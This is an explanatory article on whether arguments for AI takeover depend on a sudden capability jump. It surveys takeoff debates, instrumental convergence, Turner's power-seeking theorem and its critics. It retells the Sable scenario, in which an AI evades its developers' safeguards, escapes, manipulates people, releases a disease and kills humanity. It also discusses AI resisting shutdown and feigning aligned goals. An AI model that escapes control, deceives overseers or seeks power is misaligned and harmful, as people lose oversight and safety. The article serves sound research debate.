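# Does an AI takeover require a sudden, unnoticed jump in capability?

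## What the dispute over sudden capability gains is about

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems irreversibly gain control of the world against human wishes. Researchers who worry about it mostly have *misaligned* systems in mind, meaning systems whose goals conflict with what their developers or humanity want. A misaligned system would probably need more than a schoolchild's abilities to overpower people, so arguments about takeover soon turn to how AI might get from roughly human ability to far above it, a period usually called *takeoff*. In some accounts, takeoff lasts hours or days, and one system goes from manageable to unstoppable before its developers notice. In others, it lasts years, and many systems improve in small, visible steps. People who agree that takeover is a serious danger disagree about whether the case for it depends on a sudden takeoff.

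The disagreement intensified again in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. The "it" in the title is *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in *More Was Possible* (2025). Collier also worries about superintelligence, but objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had barely mentioned a premise they needed, fast takeoff. They hold that humanity gets one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence and will therefore fail. Collier argued that this follows only if today's systems differ so much from the eventual superintelligence that researchers can learn nothing useful from studying them. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast,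 Collier argued, people get more than one attempt.

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that runaway self-improvement is plausible but "not load bearing" for the core arguments. Harms reviewed the book's main claims, which are that machines will eventually surpass people, that developers do not know how to give them reliable values, that training for competence produces goals nobody intended, and that power is useful for nearly any goal. None of these claims is about how fast capabilities grow. Harms expects catastrophe to be the most likely outcome even if capabilities rise rather slowly.

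In the comments under that reply, Collier agreed that an earlier version of the review had put it too strongly in calling an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". Her drafts had tried to distinguish between self-improvement, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, but she had chosen the most extreme wording. She still held that the book's scenario makes no sense without a radical discontinuity between earlier systems and the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas). The dispute was therefore partly about terms, which need to be defined before the rest of it can make sense.

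### Four properties of a gain

The takeover stories that critics find hardest to believe involve a capability gain with four properties. It is fast, taking hours or days. It is discontinuous, meaning far larger than expected from the earlier trend. The system's developers do not notice it happening. And it is concentrated, leaving one system or company well ahead of all others. Each of these properties can occur without the others, and does in ordinary life.

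A change can be fast, break with the past trend, go unnoticed or be concentrated, and each of these can happen without the other three. A spring tide on a flat coast covers miles of sand in an afternoon, but tide tables predict it long in advance, everyone on the beach can see it, and it comes in along the whole shore. A town that has grown by one per cent a year for a century can triple its population in the fifteen years after a mine opens nearby. That growth breaks sharply with the trend, but it is slow, shows up in every census and is spread over thousands of households. High blood pressure develops over decades in millions of people, much as doctors would predict, and most of them feel nothing. A supermarket chain can buy out its rivals one shop at a time over thirty years, at an even pace and with a notice in the local paper for each purchase, until it owns every grocery in the county.

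Joe Carlsmith made most of these distinctions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long report on takeover risk. Carlsmith separates fast, discontinuous and concentrated takeoff from two mechanisms that might drive it. These are an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and recursive self-improvement, in which a particular system repeatedly upgrades itself. Carlsmith thinks serious risks can arise without these five, although they can make an important difference. In Carlsmith's experience, some people instead assume that existential risk from misaligned AI requires some combination of them.

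That list leaves out visibility, which depends on the observers as much as on the system. For example, two companies could train identical models, but only one might run the test that reveals what the model can do.

In the 2025 exchange, Collier allowed that progress might be fairly fast and still leave room for several attempts, so her argument depended on discontinuity rather than speed. Harms thought she was treating continuous progress as if it had to be slow. *AI 2027*, a near-future scenario, extends trends that its forecasters regarded as predictable, and in one of its endings an intelligence explosion kills everyone. Harms also saw no reason why several AI systems could not take off in parallel, in which case speed would not necessarily bring concentration.

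AI capabilities can improve continuously and still improve fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since each point is barely higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but still dangerously steep. Alexander was responding to a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

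### What makes a premise necessary

A premise is *necessary* to an argument if the conclusion no longer follows without it. A risk factor makes the conclusion more likely, but the conclusion may be true without it. For example, a fire needs oxygen to spread down a street. High wind is a risk factor because it makes the fire more likely to spread, but the fire can also spread on a calm night.

Whether a sudden jump is necessary also depends on the argument. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) treats fast catastrophe as a chain of six conditions, and traces disagreement about fast takeoff to the link that each side finds implausible. For instance, if a system can only win by inventing things in the physical world, slow testing breaks the chain, however intelligent the system is. But the chain is only a sufficient condition for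 fast catastrophe, so breaking a link rules out just that route. Proof that no AI could leap ahead within a week would refute every argument that assumes such a leap, but it would not rule out slower routes.

How much hangs on the leap depends on how strong a conclusion the argument is for. Catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future, might be possible, or likely, or nearly certain, and these conclusions make very different demands. Write J for a sudden jump in capability and C for catastrophe:

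P(C) = P(J) × P(C given J) + P(no J) × P(C given no J)

To use invented numbers, someone who gives the jump a probability of 30%, and puts catastrophe at 80% with it and 20% without it, should put catastrophe at 38% overall. If the jump were ruled out, the estimate would fall to 20%, so catastrophe would still be *possible*; the jump raises the risk but isn't required. To call catastrophe *likely*, meaning more than 50% probable, this person would have to think the jump itself more likely than not, or raise the estimate for a world without one. To call it *nearly certain*, say 95% probable, they would have to change their estimates further. Even if the jump always led to catastrophe, at a 30% chance of a jump, catastrophe without one would have to be about 93% probable. Anyone nearly certain of catastrophe must therefore be close to certain of the jump, or think gradual progress is almost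 as dangerous.

Collier restated her complaint as one about near-certainty. She granted that the case was "maybe plausible" without a radical discontinuity and said she would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of death, but she could not find an argument that death was certain. A defender of the book in the same thread conceded that it offers no such argument, and hoped it would persuade readers that superintelligence is extremely dangerous. Harms claims only that catastrophe remains the most likely outcome if progress is slow, so he and Collier could both be right on this point. Yudkowsky needs a stronger argument. By Collier's account, he denies that his arguments depend on fast takeoff. If so, to justify his confidence in doom he must show that gradual progress ends almost as badly as a sudden jump. Whether it does depends largely on whether people who learn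 from weaker systems still face a first critical try, the first run of a system able to take over, when they can no longer correct a failure of alignment.

### From Good's explosion to Christiano's doublings

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an explosion would unquestionably follow. The argument describes a feedback loop but doesn't establish how fast it would run. It also depends on the loop speeding up, but each round of improvement might make the next one harder, and Carlsmith notes that such loops can peter out.

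In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" means an extremely fast intelligence explosion. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps its improvements to itself until it can emerge suddenly and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

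The nearest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If a small group could overtake everyone else by using tools to improve tools, his team looked well placed to do it. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson attributed this to the fact that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. If that holds for AI, a small team of AI minds would have no better prospects than UberTool.

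Yudkowsky thought the analogy missed what was special about minds that redesign minds. But he agreed with most of Hanson's list of factors that help one competitor pull far ahead, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices and information that does not leak, and he told Hanson that the list's proper title was "Local vs. Global Takeoff". So the dispute was at least as much about whether capability would be concentrated in one competitor as about speed. Alexander writes in his history of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), that Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected one that took anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

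Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Later writers have used different ranges. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, a fast takeoff can take months, while in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* it takes a couple of weeks at most. A three-month takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom, fast in the legal paper and slow in the governance paper.

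In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, instead measured takeoff by the growth of the world economy. He argued that slow takeoff was likelier, meaning that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. His main reason is that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three.

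The definition concerns the order of events and puts little limit on how long they take. A takeoff could meet it and be over within a decade, which would make it "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. It could even finish sooner than a "fast" one. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that AI contributes to AI research throughout a smooth takeoff, but contributes little until near the end of a sharp one. The post recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Commenters replied that no single pair of terms would be enough, and some wanted to specify lengths of time or ask how concentrated power would become.

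In Alexander's telling, Yudkowsky replies to Christiano that progress may look smooth in hindsight, to someone who has found the right quantity to plot. But people living through it, watching the measures they care about, could see very little change for years and then a great deal at once.

### Whether the classic arguments assumed a fast takeoff

Many people now doubt that AI will have a fast takeoff. If the older writers on AI risk relied on one, readers who were alarmed by those writers have reason to reconsider. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Ben Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had a record of dramatic and overconfident forecasts, including one that AI progress would be extremely discontinuous and localised. One commenter objected that Garfinkel had misdescribed the early arguments, and could not recall any writing in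 which a fast takeoff was a necessary part of them.

Garfinkel replied by citing what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written. Yudkowsky, in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, had rested the case on three claims: that intelligence can serve almost any goal, that very different goals give reasons to seek the same resources, and that AIs may gain capability very rapidly, or reach large differences in capability, or some mixture of the two. Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* relies on a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let one project shape the future. To support the claim that a project could gain such a lead, he discusses fast takeoff at length before he turns to what an AI would want.

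Fast takeoff was an important part of the arguments in these texts, but the texts don't show that the conclusion needed it. Yudkowsky's third claim contains an "or", so a large gap in ability would satisfy it even if the gap opened slowly. Garfinkel himself noted that the wording was ambiguous. Bostrom uses speed to make concentration believable, so another route to concentration would support his argument equally well.

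The commenter then offered a partial compromise. They said the core premise of the classic arguments had been a takeoff lasting anywhere from a week to ten years, and that it made little difference to the basic case whether it took a week or a year. Ten years would not count as fast on Bostrom's scale, and would hardly seem fast to a reader imagining a machine that wakes up overnight. In later reflections on the post, Garfinkel restated his point as a claim that in the early and mid-2000s it was unreasonable to be very sure of a fast takeoff, because its supporters had not yet dealt with many of the possible arguments for a slow one. The commenter granted that five years or more spent around human level would make the situation look very different. The argument as its defenders understood it therefore did limit how long a takeoff could last, but the limit was a matter of years.

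## The premises of the argument from instrumental convergence

Most arguments that a capable AI would try to take over start from a distinction between two kinds of goal. An agent pursues a *final* goal for its own sake, and an *instrumental* goal because it helps with something else. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same instrumental ones, such as survival, resources and power. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares this to driving, where almost all drivers have to stop for fuel, whatever their destination. If AI systems are like this, people can predict some of a superintelligence's instrumental goals without knowing its final ones. The prediction is alarming because people use the same resources and might switch the system off.

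The full argument has six premises:

1. Developers build AI that is better than people at the kinds of work that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals over long periods.
3. Some of those goals are misaligned.
4. Power over people would serve the misaligned goals, well enough that the systems try to get it.
5. The systems are able to gain decisive power, meaning enough that people cannot take it back.
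6. People do not stop them in time.

Only the last premise is about speed, and it compares how fast the danger grows with how fast people respond. A sudden leap in capability would help AI outpace the response, but AI could also outpace a slow response without one. For example, a law that takes six years to pass can come too late for a danger that takes five years to develop.

Pace still affects how probable some of the premises are. It matters a good deal to whether developers will build such systems by a given date, but hardly at all to whether they will ever build them. Slower progress makes misaligned goals less likely, because researchers have longer to learn how to align systems. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms allows that people might learn to do this before the systems become dangerous. A system that leaps ahead of everyone else could gain decisive power more easily and would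 be harder to stop. But pace has little to do with whether power is useful, since power gained slowly is as useful as power gained suddenly.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's two theses

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced goal-seeking systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Careful designers could counteract them, so the argument needs a separate reason to think that designers will fail.

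In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. This is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't tell us how easy it would be to give an AI any particular goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate goals would help achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list of these intermediate goals is close to Omohundro's: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

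Bostrom qualified nearly every item on his list. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Agents without readily available technology, or that compete with others of similar strength, may lose more than they gain by gathering resources. The case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Even if it only wanted 32 paperclips, it could keep using spare resources to check that it had really made 32, provided that checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. This version of the argument depends on the system having great ability and a commanding lead, but not on how it got them.

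At the end of the paper, Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produces more digits. If it then finds itself in a situation where destroying humanity would produce more, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Its behaviour would change suddenly, but its abilities could have been increasing gradually for years.

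### What Turner's theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the convergence thesis for a simple mathematical model, the Markov decision process. The model has a finite set of states, and an agent moves between them by choosing actions. The agent collects a state's reward at every step it spends there. A discount rate, γ, sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the largest total reward after discounting.

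Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward of s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets for starting in s. The fraction in front converts a sum over all future steps into an average per step.

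Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it likes. The shutdown state and the two room states each have a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After shutdown, the agent collects the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so the power of the shutdown state is 1/2. In the room, the agent can pick the better of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average, so the room gives it more power.

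The theorem also covers cases without random draws. For example, the rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six ways. In two of them, shutdown gets the 3, and an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will shut down. In the other four, the 3 goes to A or B, and the agent enters the room. If the room had nine states instead of two, shutdown would be the best choice in one assignment in ten.

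Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Suppose one action gives an agent a copy of every option that another action gives, perhaps with some extra ones, and the agent can reach each set of options only by taking the corresponding action. Then, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to outcomes favour the first action as favour the second. Since shutdown is usually a single state the agent cannot leave, most assignments favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's real score.

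The proof needs strong assumptions. It covers only finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and only optimal policies, which real systems rarely learn. The options must match exactly. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. The theorem counts assignments of reward without weighting them by how likely developers are to choose them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They also acknowledge that they do not yet know when power-seeking would disempower others, and they conjecture that optimal agents would hoard resources at others' expense.

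The result is not true by definition, even though any agent benefits from being better able to achieve goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows this with a small environment with random rewards, where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time, because seeking power there is a detour.

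The agent's ability never changes in these models. It acts optimally at every step, and γ measures only its patience. The theorem therefore cannot depend on a fast takeoff. For the same reason, it does not show when real systems might become able to seek power on a large scale, and Turner and colleagues make no claim about that.

### Carlsmith's estimates

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives probabilities for a similar chain of premises. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain. "Agentic" systems make plans and carry them out.

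| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
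| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the six premises mentions a sudden jump, yet Carlsmith regards his argument as a version of the one behind much of the concern about misaligned AI. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) later restated his premises in slightly different terms, including the claim that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are still in training. This claim is also about a system's properties, regardless of how quickly it acquired them.

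A sudden jump would probably have its largest effect on the fifth estimate, the chance that power-seeking grows until humanity has lost control. To illustrate, if a jump doubled this estimate to 80%, the total risk would rise to about 10%, and if slow progress gave people enough warning to halve it to 20%, the total risk would fall to about 2.6%.

Carlsmith's figures support the conclusion that catastrophe is possible, and probable enough to worry about, but they do not come close to making it likely. The six estimates would have to average about 89% for their combined probability to reach 50%, and about 99% for it to reach 95%. Anyone who is nearly certain of catastrophe by this route must be nearly certain of every step, including steps that don't depend on how fast capabilities improve.

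### Grace's gaps in the case

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, written for AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) looked for gaps in the argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"). In her summary of that argument, AI could end up in control either by destroying humanity rapidly or by gradually accumulating power and resources, and the argument needs only one of these to work. Only one of her sixteen counterarguments is directly about how fast intelligence would grow. In it, Grace points out that technology already helps to improve technology without producing a superintelligence in minutes. If she is right, the rapid route is less plausible, but the gradual one is still open.

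Several of her objections concern whether AI would pursue goals in the dangerous way. The argument assumes something like a *utility maximiser*, which always takes whatever action best serves a fixed measure of value. But a machine could reliably keep a house tidy by following a huge number of if-then rules, and never look for new ways to tidy it or try to upgrade itself. Customers might prefer such machines because they are predictable. Many goals are also short-term. Someone who wants to win the timed chess game in front of them has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for better chess training. Developers have since gone beyond simple tools and put a lot of effort into agents that work through long tasks on their own. But an agent can work on a task for days without caring what happens in the next century.

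One reply is that a system able to rewrite itself would remove inconsistencies in its preferences until it behaved like a maximiser. Grace doubts that this always works. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with how it ranks oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular. The reply is also more convincing if the system rewrites itself many times quickly. If people choose between versions along the way, they can keep choosing the predictable ones. This defence of long-term goals therefore relies on fast self-improvement, but the argument as a whole does not need it, since developers could deliberately build systems with long-term goals.

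Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Image models learned what faces look like without leaving off the nose, and an AI might learn human values at least as well. People's values also differ, and nobody regards every difference as a catastrophe. But an image model only has to produce typical faces, while a powerful agent would search for whatever scores highest by its own standards. It could end up far from anything in its training, where a small error might matter much more. Grace herself adds that a system that understands its situation might pretend to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue others, in which case its real goals could be arbitrarily far from the intended ones.

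On whether AI could overpower humanity, Grace argues that people owe most of their power to shared knowledge and cooperation. A stone-age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive, among them. This is a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could conquer the world in a week, but a weaker objection to a slow takeover by many systems, since Grace guesses they would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating.

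Grace's broadest objection is that the argument would also apply to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do things no individual can. People worry about corporations, but seldom expect them to end humanity. The obvious answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or leak secrets. Grace replies that proponents should then include this point in the argument and show that AI lacks such restraints. Overall, she considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

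### Why useful things go unpursued

One of Grace's objections is that power can be useful for a goal but too hard to get to be worth pursuing. She would like some good romance, and taking over the universe would probably help if it took no effort, but it is so hard that she never considers it. An AI would presumably find it easier than she would. Whether takeover would be the best way for an AI to pursue most goals depends on how much easier, and showing that power is useful does not settle that.

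In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue certain things from the claim that those things would help them achieve their goals. Gallow rejects this inference. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, he says, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent, whom he calls Sia, would do if her desires were random. In his model, she is no more likely to favour one outcome than another, and how much she likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes any other. He proves that she is equally likely to prefer either option in a one-off choice between two. With more options, or a series of choices, small biases appear. She leans towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires or give her more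 choices later. In one illustration, she picks the three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources. If Sia is a disruptive new agent, keeping her alive might leave more to chance than ending her life.

Gallow confirms only one item on Bostrom's list, the bias towards preserving desires, and even that is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

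The weakest part of Gallow's model is the assumption that Sia's feelings about different worlds are unrelated. An agent that wants paperclips will probably like any world with a lot of them, and the same steel and electricity would help bring about many of those worlds. When commenters questioned his assumptions, Gallow replied that anyone who objects to his probability distribution over desires should say which one to use instead. That is a fair demand, but nobody knows the distribution of goals that AI training produces. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by arguing that people's ability to override an agent is a disadvantage to that agent whatever its goals. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

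Thorstad (2026) raises a further objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Even if agents pursue power, they may not pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Thorstad has many uses for money, but would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument works only if AI systems want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may place at least some value on the welfare of the people who live in them.

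Thorstad also argues that Turner's theorem cannot fill this gap. The theorem implies that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, but that is very different from wanting to disempower humanity. Suppose also that designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. Either real agents would go, which gives designers an easy way to make them safe, or they would recognise that Dreamland amounts to being shut down, in which case the number of options is a poor guide to what they will do.

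Thorstad's last objection to the theorem is that values are not formed by reassigning rewards at random. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime, but decent people are not decent by luck, because upbringing and moral learning do not shuffle values. AI training might not shuffle them either. Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that designers choose rewards with care, but replied that it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage dangerous power-seeking. The dispute is then about how well training works, and therefore about whether the AI's goals will be misaligned.

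Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited form of convergence against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. Tarsney measures power by the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Some positions would let an agent do everything it can do now, and also do a little better in every direction. Tarsney proves that any agent that maximises expected utility, and is not indifferent between all outcomes, would prefer to move to such a position and would accept some small risk or loss to do so. Survival usually widens an agent's range in at least a weaker sense, since an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing.

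Real choices are rarely so clear, because each option usually closes off something that another leaves open. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that finds only one outcome bad does better in the first position, where it can rule that outcome out, than in the second, where the bad outcome would still have a 1/6 chance. An agent that finds only one outcome good does better in the second, where it can give that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't tell which position an agent is likelier to choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can avoid this problem in every case.

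The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would be tempted by such power, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world of many strong rivals, where no agent can hope to gain that much power, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do. The argument therefore depends more on how much power an agent could gain than on how quickly it could gain it. It would require a sudden jump in capability only if no AI system, or group of systems acting together, could come close to such power gradually.

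Tarsney says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, though he does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Gallow's results do little to reduce this worry. In a realistic decision between three options, Gallow's agent, Sia, has at least a 25% chance of choosing any one of them, and one might be a grab for power.

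### What existing systems do with badly specified goals

Some simple AI systems have already pursued goals that nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent whose trainers rewarded it for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another agent learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys for their own sake, so where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Both cases support the premise that training can produce misaligned goals, but neither is good evidence of power-seeking. The bucket gave the first agent no control over anyone, and the second agent wanted the keys themselves rather than anything they would help it do, even though its collecting looks like hoarding. Thorstad adds that no known case of this kind comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require,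 and that many involve very simple systems.

Thorstad also gives some evidence that language models would not pursue goals at all costs. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that models with this much moral understanding are less likely to exploit a badly specified goal.

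A model's answer about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of how it would act, since it gives up nothing by refusing. A misaligned system could also refuse because, as Thorstad acknowledges, announcing a plan to disempower humanity would hardly help it. GPT-4o's refusal is better evidence that it could tell which methods people would object to. The refusal doesn't show whether the model would use that knowledge in the middle of a long task, when an objectionable method was the easiest way to finish.

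## The overnight jump in the Sable story

Yudkowsky and Soares turn these premises into a story in Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable becomes dangerous in a single night, escapes from its developers and eventually kills everyone. They present the story as an illustration, and write in *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page in the book's online supplement, that the arguments in Part I "are what ultimately carry the case". Some reviewers have still taken the first night as evidence that the argument relies on a sudden jump.

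### What happens in the story

A company called Galvanic builds Sable. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls the company DeepAI. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, which retold the story in a video, quotes the book's description of Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, so it can retain what it learns. It reasons mostly in vectors, each a list of 16,384 numbers, instead of words. It also has "parallel scaling", so it performs better the more machines it runs on at once. The book compares this to 200,000 brains sharing their memories rather than 200,000 people talking. Galvanic's training method is new, so nobody knows in advance what Sable will be able to do.

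Galvanic tests Sable by running it on hard maths problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 GPUs. Sable's training has left it tending to pursue knowledge and skill, so it spends part of the night learning to think better. Its thoughts about how to think build up until it is reasoning in new concepts, as different from its old ones as science is from folk theory. Galvanic's safeguards don't work on this kind of thought, and Sable decides to improve itself and escape.

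Galvanic plans to publicise the maths results and sell a weaker model rather than release the full version of Sable. But the company will train Sable further on its answers, so Sable uses them to pass its new aims on to later models. Once the weaker model is on sale, copies of it begin to work together. Some get Sable out of the company and run it on rented computers, which they pay for with stolen cryptocurrency. Sable then gathers money, laboratories, robot factories and human helpers, including people who believe Sable is their boyfriend. It also sabotages rival AI companies and makes sure Galvanic's next models serve it.

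At this stage Sable avoids killing everyone, because it still needs people to keep the data centres running. It also avoids making itself superintelligent, because it isn't sure the result would share its goals. Instead it releases a disease that feels like a mild cold but gives people an average of twelve kinds of cancer a month later. The disease keeps mutating, so people keep needing new cures. They give Sable enormous computing power to find them, and use AI to do the work of people who are ill.

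Sable eventually has enough computing power to solve its own alignment problem, and quickly becomes superintelligent. It no longer needs people, and either kills them directly or lets its industry grow until nobody can survive, perhaps because the factories give off enough heat to boil the seas.

### The size and cost of the first night

The book's figures make it possible to check how much thinking Sable does. Each GPU produces a hundred vectors a second, and sixteen hours is 57,600 seconds:

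100 × 200,000 × 57,600 = 1.152 trillion vectors

Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a vector is worth one English word, and that a person thinks 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day, or 192,000 words a day. They conclude that a person would need 14,000 years to match one night of Sable's thinking. That figure is right for one trillion vectors, but the full 1.152 trillion would take about 16,400 years.

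A single GPU, however, produces only 5.76 million vectors in the night, which is thirty days of human thought by the same measure. The thousands of years come from adding up 200,000 separate months. Two hundred thousand people with a month each could not usually do what one person could do in 16,400 years, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. Parallel scaling is the assumption that Sable can largely avoid this problem by sharing what each part of it learns. Without that assumption, the run would be much less powerful.

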